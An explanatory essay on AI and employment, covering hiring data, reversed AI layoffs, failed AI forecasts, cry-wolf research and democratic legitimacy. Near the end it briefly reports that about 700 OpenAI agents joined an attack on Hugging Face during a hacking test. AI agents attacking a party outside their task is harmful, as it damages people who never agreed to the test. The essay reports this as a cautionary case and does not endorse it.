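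In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring as employees relied more on AI agents. The share fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But the company had tripled in size in a year. If technical hiring also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, the number of junior hires would have stayed at 27. AI still had some effect, since about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of it. Most companies are growing much more slowly than Anthropic, so a similar fall in their junior share would leave far fewer junior openings.

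### Employers who changed their minds

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the country's workplace tribunal, saying calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and offered to let the staff stay.

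Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had gone further. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and its workforce shrank for more than a year, mainly because it didn't replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people for customer service again. Both companies were already using AI when they made their decisions, so the cuts weren't purely anticipatory. Their managers misjudged how much of the work AI could do and how well.

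Surveys suggest that such regrets are common, though the companies that publish them often sell related services. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, reported in 2025 that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made people redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% admitted to wrong decisions, or about one in five of all the leaders surveyed. Custers cites a report by the research firm Forrester that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs. That figure may come from Orgvue's survey, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

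In a survey by Careerminds, which sells job-search help for laid-off staff, 35.6% of employers had rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut, according to HRD. Nearly a third had rehired for 25% to 50% of them. Some leaders said their AI tools had underperformed or needed more human judgement than expected. Rehiring may not help the people who were laid off. Forrester predicts that employers will reverse about half of AI layoffs, but often by hiring abroad or paying less.

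### The Stanford "Canaries" studies

Young people are the most likely to suffer from a hiring freeze, since many are looking for their first job. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used monthly payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. By the researchers' August 2026 update, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

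The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment in the less exposed ones, so it isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. The gap would be 19% if employment in the less exposed jobs grew from 100 to 110 while employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89, a loss of only 11 jobs. Neely notes that the gap came mostly from weaker hiring and that the researchers leave open how much of it AI caused.

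Critics have other explanations. Advertised jobs for American software developers began to fall in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and from 2022 a tax change made software development more expensive for them. The Stanford team addressed part of this objection by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that touches all of a company's staff equally. But the tax change affects programmers more than their colleagues in sales, so the comparison doesn't fully remove its effect. A 2025 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology.

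Anthropic's economists found a similar pattern in different data in a March 2026 report, estimating that the rate at which young people found jobs in AI-exposed occupations had dropped by about 14% since 2022, with no such drop for workers over 25. They saw no clear rise in unemployment. They also considered other explanations, according to the Australian business site Switzer: young people may be staying in their current jobs, taking different ones or returning to study.

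Employers don't always blame AI for weaker hiring. The chief executive of the Indian company Tech Mahindra attributed its lower intake of graduates to the "demand environment", according to The New Indian Express' *AI not cutting jobs yet, but entry-level hiring shows signs of slowdown*. Infosys, a competitor of Tech Mahindra, had hired about 18,000 graduates and was on track for 20,000.

The Stanford and Anthropic data are stronger evidence that young people in exposed occupations are having trouble finding work than that employers are anticipating AI. The March report estimated that AI could theoretically help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs but was being used for only about 33%. A drop in hiring at that level of use fits anticipatory freezes, but it also fits AI taking over the simple tasks that companies used to give to juniors, or a downturn largely unrelated to AI.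 To separate these causes, researchers would need to know why employers left particular positions unfilled.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, though he allowed that it might take ten. Someone starting medical school in the US that year would have needed about nine years to qualify as a radiologist, so they would have finished after the five-year date but shortly before the ten-year one.

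Some medical students took such forecasts seriously. In a 2019 survey of 322 Canadian students by Gong and colleagues, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future and 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. About one-sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI had put them off. Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 British medical students, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. These surveys recorded intentions, and students interested enough in AI to answer may have been more worried about it than others.

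In the US, radiology programmes continued to fill nearly all their training places. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that they had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at record highs. Hospitals were ordering more scans, and radiologists do much more than read images, including advising colleagues and talking to patients. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

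Hinton was mostly right about capability, since AI systems soon matched specialists at spotting particular conditions in test images. He overestimated how soon AI could do the whole job, and he didn't allow for growing demand. If American medical schools and hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage of radiologists in 2025 would have been much worse. The radiology case doesn't show that today's students can safely ignore AI, because current models can do a much wider range of work than the narrow systems of 2016.

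### Students and computer science

Students now face a similar choice about computer science. The University of California's enrolment in the subject fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. In a survey by the Computing Research Association that autumn, 62% of computing departments reported fewer undergraduates. Some students moved to other technical subjects, including new degrees in AI.

AI may have discouraged these students, but weak hiring probably would have done so anyway. After the technology stock crash of 2000, the number of new computer-science majors at leading North American departments fell by half in seven years. More recently, the job market for graduates was already poor before most companies used generative AI. In 2023, 6.1% of recent computer-science graduates were unemployed, about twice the rate for art history graduates, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One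 reason is that the number of computer-science degrees had more than doubled in a decade, which increased competition for jobs.

Researchers could separate the two causes by looking at subjects that lead to AI-exposed jobs where hiring is still strong. If students are leaving those subjects too, they are probably reacting to AI, but if they are leaving only subjects with weak hiring, the job market is enough to explain it. Asking students for their reasons is less reliable, because many learn about the job market from news stories that blame AI for layoffs. AI washing can therefore mislead students as well as investors. A 17-year-old who reads that a company replaced its programmers with AI might give up on programming, even though the company actually cut those jobs because it had lost customers.

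Students also hear forecasts from executives whose companies sell AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* reports that AI leaders have softened such warnings since May 2026, and argues that they did so because their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also mentions public anger about AI and slower job losses than feared. Students who chose a degree in 2025 because of the earlier warnings can't switch subjects each time the forecasts change.

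### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI and jobs can become what the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948 called self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because people believe them. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Suppose companies stop hiring junior payroll clerks because they expect AI to do all payroll work within five years. If AI can't do it by then, the companies will still need people who can handle unusual cases, but nobody will have spent those five years learning how. The companies may then give the work to AI even if it makes mistakes, because they can't find anyone to do it.

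Neely gives an example from the Anthropic interviews of a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to get data from its systems themselves. But juniors learn which results to question by writing data queries and defending them to their bosses. Each company also has an incentive to let others do the training, since it can hire experienced people from competitors. If every company does this, there will eventually be no experienced people left to hire.

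Some forecasts fail because people act on them. Suppose employers need 100 new programmers a year, and a forecast of AI progress persuades 40% of the students who would have filled those jobs to study something else. If AI then reduces demand by only 20%, employers will want 80 graduates but only 60 will be available. The forecast was right that demand would fall, but the students who ignored it will have their choice of jobs. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman described cycles of this kind in engineering. Students chose the subject when salaries were high and avoided it when salaries were low. Because they graduated about four years later, their numbers could by then produce a surplus or a shortage.

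Radiology doesn't clearly fit either pattern. Hinton's forecast can't have caused its own failure by scaring students away, because US training places continued to fill. Demand for radiologists would have grown even if he had said nothing.

If Ma is right, announcing AI layoffs also makes the remaining employees less willing to use AI, so productivity rises less than managers expected. Building a good AI system for a job usually requires help from people who do that job well. According to Qubit, one person Anthropic interviewed compared requesting this help to asking experts to dig their own graves. Maria might be willing to teach an AI system the exceptions in her company's overtime rules if she expected to supervise it afterwards, but she has little reason to do so if she expects to be dismissed.

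A forecast that AI will replace programmers can be self-fulfilling at one time and self-defeating at another. If it deters students from learning to program, the resulting shortage would raise programmers' pay, which would bring students back but also give employers more reason to automate the work. Which happens first depends on how fast AI improves and how long it takes to train people. Judging a forecast of AI's effect on jobs only by whether employment fell is therefore risky, because the forecast may have caused the fall.

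### Which decisions can be reversed

| Decision | Time needed to reverse it | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Weeks or months, if the former staff are still available | Knowledge of the people who have found other jobs, and the trust of those who stayed |
| Hiring freeze | Weeks to start hiring again, years to make up for missed training | Experience that young people would have gained |
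| Choice of degree | Perhaps a term for a first-year student, several years for a graduate | Tuition fees and years of earnings |

Layoffs do the most immediate harm to workers, but they are also the easiest mistake to notice. The Commonwealth Bank could reverse its layoffs within about a month because calls were still coming in and the staff hadn't left. A hiring freeze costs an employer little at first, and the resulting shortage of experienced staff may not become a problem until the managers who ordered the freeze have left. To measure the loss, a government would have to count unfilled entry-level positions as well as layoffs.

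Missing out on a good first job can lower a young person's earnings for years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz studied Canadian men who graduated during recessions and found that they initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in normal times. The gap took about ten years to close. Graduates who face a hiring freeze caused by mistaken expectations about AI might recover sooner if companies quickly realise their error, or later if the freeze lasts longer than a typical recession.

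Waiting is often a good response to uncertainty, but some people can wait more easily than others. An employer can keep a payroll clerk until an AI system has run the payroll correctly for a few months. A school leaver can postpone university for a year but eventually has to choose something. One who overestimates AI may avoid a profession that will still need people in ten years, while one who underestimates it may spend four years learning tasks that software will do by graduation. A degree that leads to several occupations reduces both risks, though it may take longer than specialised training to lead to a well-paid job.

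Some workers are better able than others to challenge an employer's forecast. The 45 people at the Commonwealth Bank had a union, which could show that calls were increasing. When a forecast leads an employer not to advertise a job, graduates who might have applied don't know there is a decision to challenge.

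## Whether early warnings that fail weaken later ones

People who acted on a forecast that failed may ignore the next one, even if it is right. Overestimating AI today could then lead to underestimating it later. Suppose Maria heard in 2014 that software and robots would take one in three jobs by 2025. She spent her savings on a course she didn't need, and now she ignores warnings that AI agents will soon run payrolls. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. They have studied it mostly with weather warnings, and their results conflict.

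### When it makes sense to stop listening

It can be reasonable to discount a forecaster who has been wrong. Suppose Maria thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with warnings that come true 60% of the time, or bad, with warnings that come true 10% of the time. She should give the first warning a 35% chance. If it fails, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the forecaster is good at

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

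After one failed warning, Maria should give the next one only a 25% chance of coming true, and after a second failure, 18%. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/L. If a course costs a fifth of what Maria would lose without it, the threshold is 20%, so she should still take the course after one failed warning but not after two.

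People would be wrong to blame one forecaster for another's failure. A car company's missed launch date is little evidence about the accuracy of an economist's forecast of layoffs. It would also be a mistake to treat every event that doesn't happen as a failed forecast, because when a forecaster correctly gives events a 20% chance, about four out of five won't happen.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, with other measured factors held constant. Longer notice reduced deaths by about as much. They concluded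 that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by warning either more or less readily, since the extra false alarms from warning more readily would cancel the benefit.

Deaths are a better measure than people's own accounts of what they did, but they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings how they had responded. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower with each additional ten points in the county's false-alarm ratio. Yet residents' impressions of how common false alarms were didn't match the actual ratio and didn't predict what they did. It is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of a failure rate they haven't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

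*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a larger survey, of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the real figure for their counties was about 87%. The real figure did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and the study's estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found. People who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44% also said they would be more critical of them. The two surveys covered different regions and years, and phone alerts had become common between them.

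Single, well-publicised failures also seem to do limited damage. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still motivated to follow such alerts. Respondents tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts, perhaps because missiles had been a real danger almost daily for a year. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that after an earthquake prediction failed, some people considered the news reports about it less believable, but others considered them more believable or didn't change their minds.

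The cry wolf effect probably exists, but it does not always occur and is sometimes small. It could be stronger for warnings about AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so even a warning with a small chance of being right is worth following, but retraining for a new occupation can take years, so a small loss of trust may be enough to stop someone from doing it.

### Stating the odds

A forecaster can try to keep people's trust by warning less often, or by telling them how likely the event is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, compared these two approaches in a laboratory game. The analysis covered 354 students, who each decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt when the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. Most students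 got advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of a freeze was above a threshold that varied between groups. Some of them also saw the probability of a freeze. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the game in detail.

| Computer advises salting at | False alarms / warnings | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
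|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 38 / 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% or more | 29 / 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% or more | 18 / 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% or more | 8 / 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Even with the best advice, which used a 20% threshold, almost two out of three warnings were false alarms. Students who followed that advice every night would have had an expected cost of $920. Students given only the advice did worse than that, and also showing the probability closed almost half the gap and led students to follow the advice more often. Raising the threshold to 30% removed 11 false alarms but didn't significantly improve decisions, trust or compliance. Students who received the most false alarms did worst, which is a cry wolf effect, but stating the probability made a bigger difference.

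Stating a probability can also make people less likely to take precautions. In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was around 20%, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worthwhile. A warning of a 5% chance of an AI disaster may have the same effect, since listeners may conclude only that the disaster probably won't happen. The warning should therefore also explain why a 5% chance is enough to justify precautions.

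Admitting uncertainty protects trust mainly when a forecast turns out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. The two groups trusted the speaker equally. They then read that the vaccine was actually nearer to 40% effective, lower than either announcement had said. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the single figure, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, about 63% of the group that read the range would trust the speaker more than the average person in the other group did.

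The way uncertainty is expressed also affects trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, giving a range for British unemployment figures did not reduce trust in the civil servants responsible for them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that people found information less trustworthy when it came with a vague statement that it was uncertain than with a numerical range.

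### The Year 2000 problem

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it. In Wellington, New Zealand, people were evacuated because dangerous waves were forecast. The waves were extreme but did little damage on shore, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026, *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems to avoid "emergency fatigue"*). Such criticism is even harder to answer when preparation prevents the harm, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

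The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) is the standard example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900 and might miscalculate interest, reject valid cards or stop working. The problem was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting these errors. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. When few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

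The quiet New Year couldn't settle the matter on its own. If H is the harm that would have occurred without preparation, and e is the share of it that preparation prevented, the harm people observe is

H × (1 − e)

If a threat causes $1 billion in damage after people prepare for it, the preparation may have been useless, or it may have prevented 99% of what would have been $100 billion in damage. Researchers can tell which only by looking at places that faced a similar threat but prepared much less.

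In 2005, the economist John Quiggin compared countries that had spent heavily on preparing for the Y2K bug with countries that had not. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States or Australia, yet they also had few serious failures. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had done nothing to prepare, but on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, which was close to normal. Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary and that many organisations could have waited to see what broke.

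Comparing countries and firms that prepared for the Y2K bug with those that did not makes preparation look less useful than it was, because the unprepared benefited from other people's work. A small business in Italy often used the same commercial software as one in Ohio, already fixed by the supplier. Some of the countries that spent little also depended less on computers. No large bank left its old systems untouched, so none can serve as a comparison. The failures that slipped through could be serious. In Sheffield, England, a date error made a hospital computer miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. So preparation was probably worthwhile for banks, hospitals and power grids, while much of the checking of ordinary office equipment was waste.

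Researchers can use the same test for AI. They can check whether AI models with weaker safeguards do more harm than otherwise similar models with stronger ones. To study the deepfakes that were expected to distort the 2024 elections, they can compare American states that had laws against deepfakes with states that didn't. Such comparisons are easier if someone plans them before the precautions take effect.

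### AI forecasts whose dates have passed

Many well-known forecasts about AI named a date that has now passed.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Did not happen |
| Gartner: software, robots and smart machines take one in three jobs | 2014 | 2025 | Did not happen |
| John Zimmer, Lyft's president: most Lyft rides are in driverless cars | 2016 | 2021 | Did not happen |
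| Survey of AI researchers: 50% chance that AI can write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Happened by about 2023 |
| Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Did not happen; Tesla started a small service in 2025 |

The table can't show how often AI forecasts fail, because famous mistakes are easier to remember than modest forecasts that came true. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala more systematically collected 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed.

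A forecast that misses its date can still be right about the direction of change. By spring 2025 the driverless-car company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, though only in a few American cities. A taxi driver in one of those cities who decided in 2021 that driverless cars were a fantasy would have been badly prepared.

Several of these failed forecasts were companies' promises about their own products. Musk and Zimmer had reason to sound optimistic, since investors value a company more if they believe its technology is nearly ready. A researcher who warns about job losses has different motives and may have better evidence. But the public hears both as claims that AI will soon change everything, so a company's missed promise could make people doubt the researcher.

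A warning that proves wrong about one AI system can still be right about later ones, as happened with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company held back the full version, saying that people could use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers mocked this as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Seven years later, Iranian operatives were using a much more capable successor to write false news.

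### Have AI forecasters lost trust?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust AI forecasters less after a predicted date turns out to be wrong. Menon and Zhang's respondents may have found the 2026 forecast less credible than the one for 2060, but the researchers didn't test whether earlier failed forecasts were the reason. One could adapt the vaccine experiment by telling half the participants about a forecaster's past mistakes before showing everyone the same new forecast.

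The clearest historical case concerns funders. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI research hadn't produced the major results its supporters had promised, and the government then ended support for the research at most universities. Missed promises can therefore cost a field its funding, but Lighthill also had technical objections, and the researchers had promised benefits rather than warned of harm.

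More recent evidence suggests that the public hasn't stopped listening. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs has grown since 2024, even though predictions of mass job losses have missed their dates for years. Geoffrey Hinton was wrong about when AI would replace radiologists, but he is still one of the most widely quoted people warning about AI. Missed forecasts may still have reduced trust in forecasters somewhat. Growing worry doesn't rule this out, because people who doubt experts can still become worried after seeing what AI does at work.

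Officials may be less forgiving of early warnings that fail. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when it appeared, and by November he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, responded that the project should change its branding. His complaint was partly fair, because readers who saw only the title would have taken 2027 as the expected date, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered it one plausible year among many.

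### How to warn without crying wolf

A forecaster can avoid that confusion by separating the date by which something is possible from the date by which it is expected. For example, she might give AI a 10% chance of being able to do most payroll work by 2028, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2050. If it can't do the work by the end of 2028, the chance that it will by 2034 is

(50% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 44%

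The quiet years should lower Maria's estimate a little, from 50% to 44%. If the forecaster had said only that AI "could" do the work by 2028, Maria might reasonably have thought in 2029 that the whole forecast had failed.

The forecaster also has to say what would count as failure. "Do most payroll work" could mean that AI passes a test, that a few companies use it, or that most payroll clerks have lost their jobs, and these could happen many years apart. She could promise to admit she was wrong if no independent test shows AI completing a typical company's payroll by a certain year. Without such a condition, she can always claim that the change is about to arrive, and people can't learn whether to trust her.

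Precise forecasts also let forecasters earn trust by being right. In 2022 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published their odds that an AI could win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano 8%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both men had thought this unlikely, but the result is evidence in Yudkowsky's favour because he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did. Dozens of such forecasts could show who is the better forecaster, but one is far too few.

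When a warning fails, whoever issued it should explain why. Eaves and colleagues recommend public reviews after emergencies, like those California requires, which describe what happened and what officials decided. They cite research showing that false alarms needn't weaken people's response to later warnings if people understand the basis for the warning. For AI, a review might show that the systems improved as expected but companies were slow to adopt them. Maria would then know that her job had lasted because her employer was slow to change, and that she still had reason to prepare.

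## The gap between AI insiders and the public as a problem of democratic legitimacy

Even if Maria, the payroll clerk, finds a forecaster she can trust, she has no vote on how quickly AI companies build more capable systems. A few people at a few companies decide that. They have seen models that she hasn't, and most of them are far more hopeful about AI than she is. Critics say these decisions lack democratic legitimacy. A decision is legitimate in this sense if the way it was made gives the people who must live with it reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. Voters who lose a fair election, for example, can still accept the result.

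### How differently experts and the public see AI

Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the views of more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts on the next 20 years.

| View of the next 20 years | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US | 35% | 15% |
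| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| There will be fewer jobs because of AI | 64% | 39% |
| There will be fewer truck drivers because of AI | 33% | 62% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

Most of these questions ask whether AI will do good, so the answers depend on values as well as forecasts. When Pew asked what AI would be able to do, the public didn't always expect less than the experts. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to replace truck drivers. But 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely.

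The size of the gap varies between surveys. Pew found a 39-point gap between experts and the public on whether AI would be good for the country. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which used different questions and samples, the gap was less than 16 points.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that among the 57% of Americans who considered AI a high risk to society, the most common fear was that it would erode human abilities and relationships. When asked to explain their concerns in their own words, 27% mentioned this, compared with 17% who mentioned losing control of AI and 9% who mentioned job losses. One teacher worried that children would no longer struggle through problems themselves, which she saw as the essence of learning. Finding out that AI was more capable than she thought would probably make this teacher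 worry more. So correcting the public's underestimates wouldn't necessarily bring its views closer to the experts'.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI capability in 2030.

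| Scenario for 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Public | Economists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| Moderate | Almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days | 41% | 47% | 42% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than humans | 18% | 14% | 13% |

The public gave rapid progress a slightly higher probability than the economists did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, AI experts put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62%, and the public put it at 59%. The public's median forecast for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4%, close to the 2.5% median in each of the other groups.

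However, these participants weren't typical members of the public. They came from an online panel, and the survey took about eight hours on average and included background information and historical data. The scenarios may also hide some disagreement. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the slowest scenario in a related survey for describing something close to artificial general intelligence. People who expect much less than that still have to choose "slow", the same answer as people who expect exactly what the scenario describes.

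The public and the economists disagreed sharply about what the government should do. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, which would offer any adult a job paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 14% of economists. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month was favored by 48% of the public and 37% of economists. Karger and colleagues call this gap disproportionate to the small differences in the two groups' economic forecasts.

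The economists opposed the job guarantee even though they predicted that it would increase labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. They may have thought that the government would create wasteful jobs, which is a factual claim, or they may have placed less value than the public on guaranteeing everyone work. The survey can't separate these reasons, but more accurate forecasts of AI progress wouldn't resolve either disagreement.

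Views on AI progress also explained little of the disagreement among the economists. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement between economists accounted for 16.4% of it, and the rest was mostly each economist's own uncertainty. Of those 16.4 percentage points, 0.3 came from different views of how far AI would progress and 16.1 from different views of how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The 0.3 figure may be too low, because two people who choose the same scenario can imagine different AI systems. Even so, someone who knows a lot about AI models doesn't necessarily know how those models will affect the economy.

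### The legitimacy argument

One can set out the argument that the gap makes insiders' decisions illegitimate in four premises:

1. Decisions that AI companies are making now will shape everyone's future.
2. People whose future a decision will shape are owed a say in it.
3. A meaningful say requires a roughly accurate picture of what is at stake.
4. Insiders have such a picture and the public doesn't.

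If all four are true, the public lacks the say it is owed. But even a public that understood AI perfectly could lack that say if nobody consulted it.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that AGI could change economies and politics more than any earlier innovation, and that building it is a choice. A few people at a few companies are making that choice, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic". They want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, as well as what safety rules should apply.

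Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning to show that societies can refuse a technology. The comparison is weak, because few companies stood to make money from cloning people and no country risked falling behind by banning it. AI companies and governments do fear falling behind if they stop. Even if competition makes it hard for any one company to stop, each company still chooses how quickly to proceed and what precautions to take.

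The premise that these choices will shape everyone's future doesn't depend on the most dramatic forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, economists expected US labour force participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. If AI spreads as slowly as the "normal technology" view predicts, people will have more time to correct bad decisions. But some harms happen before anyone can correct the decisions behind them. METR reported that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran that test.

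### Are affected people owed a say?

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision are owed a say in it. Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the example of a woman whose choice among four suitors will greatly affect all of them, though they have no right to vote on it. Being affected by a decision therefore doesn't entitle people to a say when someone else has the right to make it.

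AI companies might claim the right to make decisions about their own products. A bakery doesn't need its neighbours' permission to sell a new kind of bread, even if a rival loses customers, but it does need to follow fire regulations, because a fire could spread next door. The more an AI company's decision exposes other people to risks they haven't accepted, the weaker its claim to decide alone. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. A payroll clerk would then deserve more influence over how her employer automates payroll than over which chatbot it buys.

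Another problem with the all-affected principle is how many people it includes. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, it would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly every decision. An American election can't give a say to everyone affected by AI. Someone in Nairobi could lose her job because of a model built in San Francisco, but she can't vote for the legislators who regulate the company.

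Some theorists therefore prefer a narrower principle, that people are owed a say in the rules they must obey. This gives Americans a claim on Congress, which can regulate AI companies, but no direct claim on the companies. Lazar and Pascal's most original argument applies even under this narrower principle. They warn that if AGI were better than people at making and enforcing rules, governments would be tempted to let it do so, and eventually to let it set their priorities. People would then have to obey decisions that no human had made. This could happen even if AGI were safe and did what it was told, because people who supervise an automated system tend to stop checking it.

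In later work, Lazar describes democracies as weaker than they have been for decades and ill-prepared for AI agents, though he thinks agents could also help them. The danger he and Pascal describe is still a possibility, not a certainty, but the decisions that could lead to it are already under way, so people have reason to demand a say now.

### How much does the public need to know?

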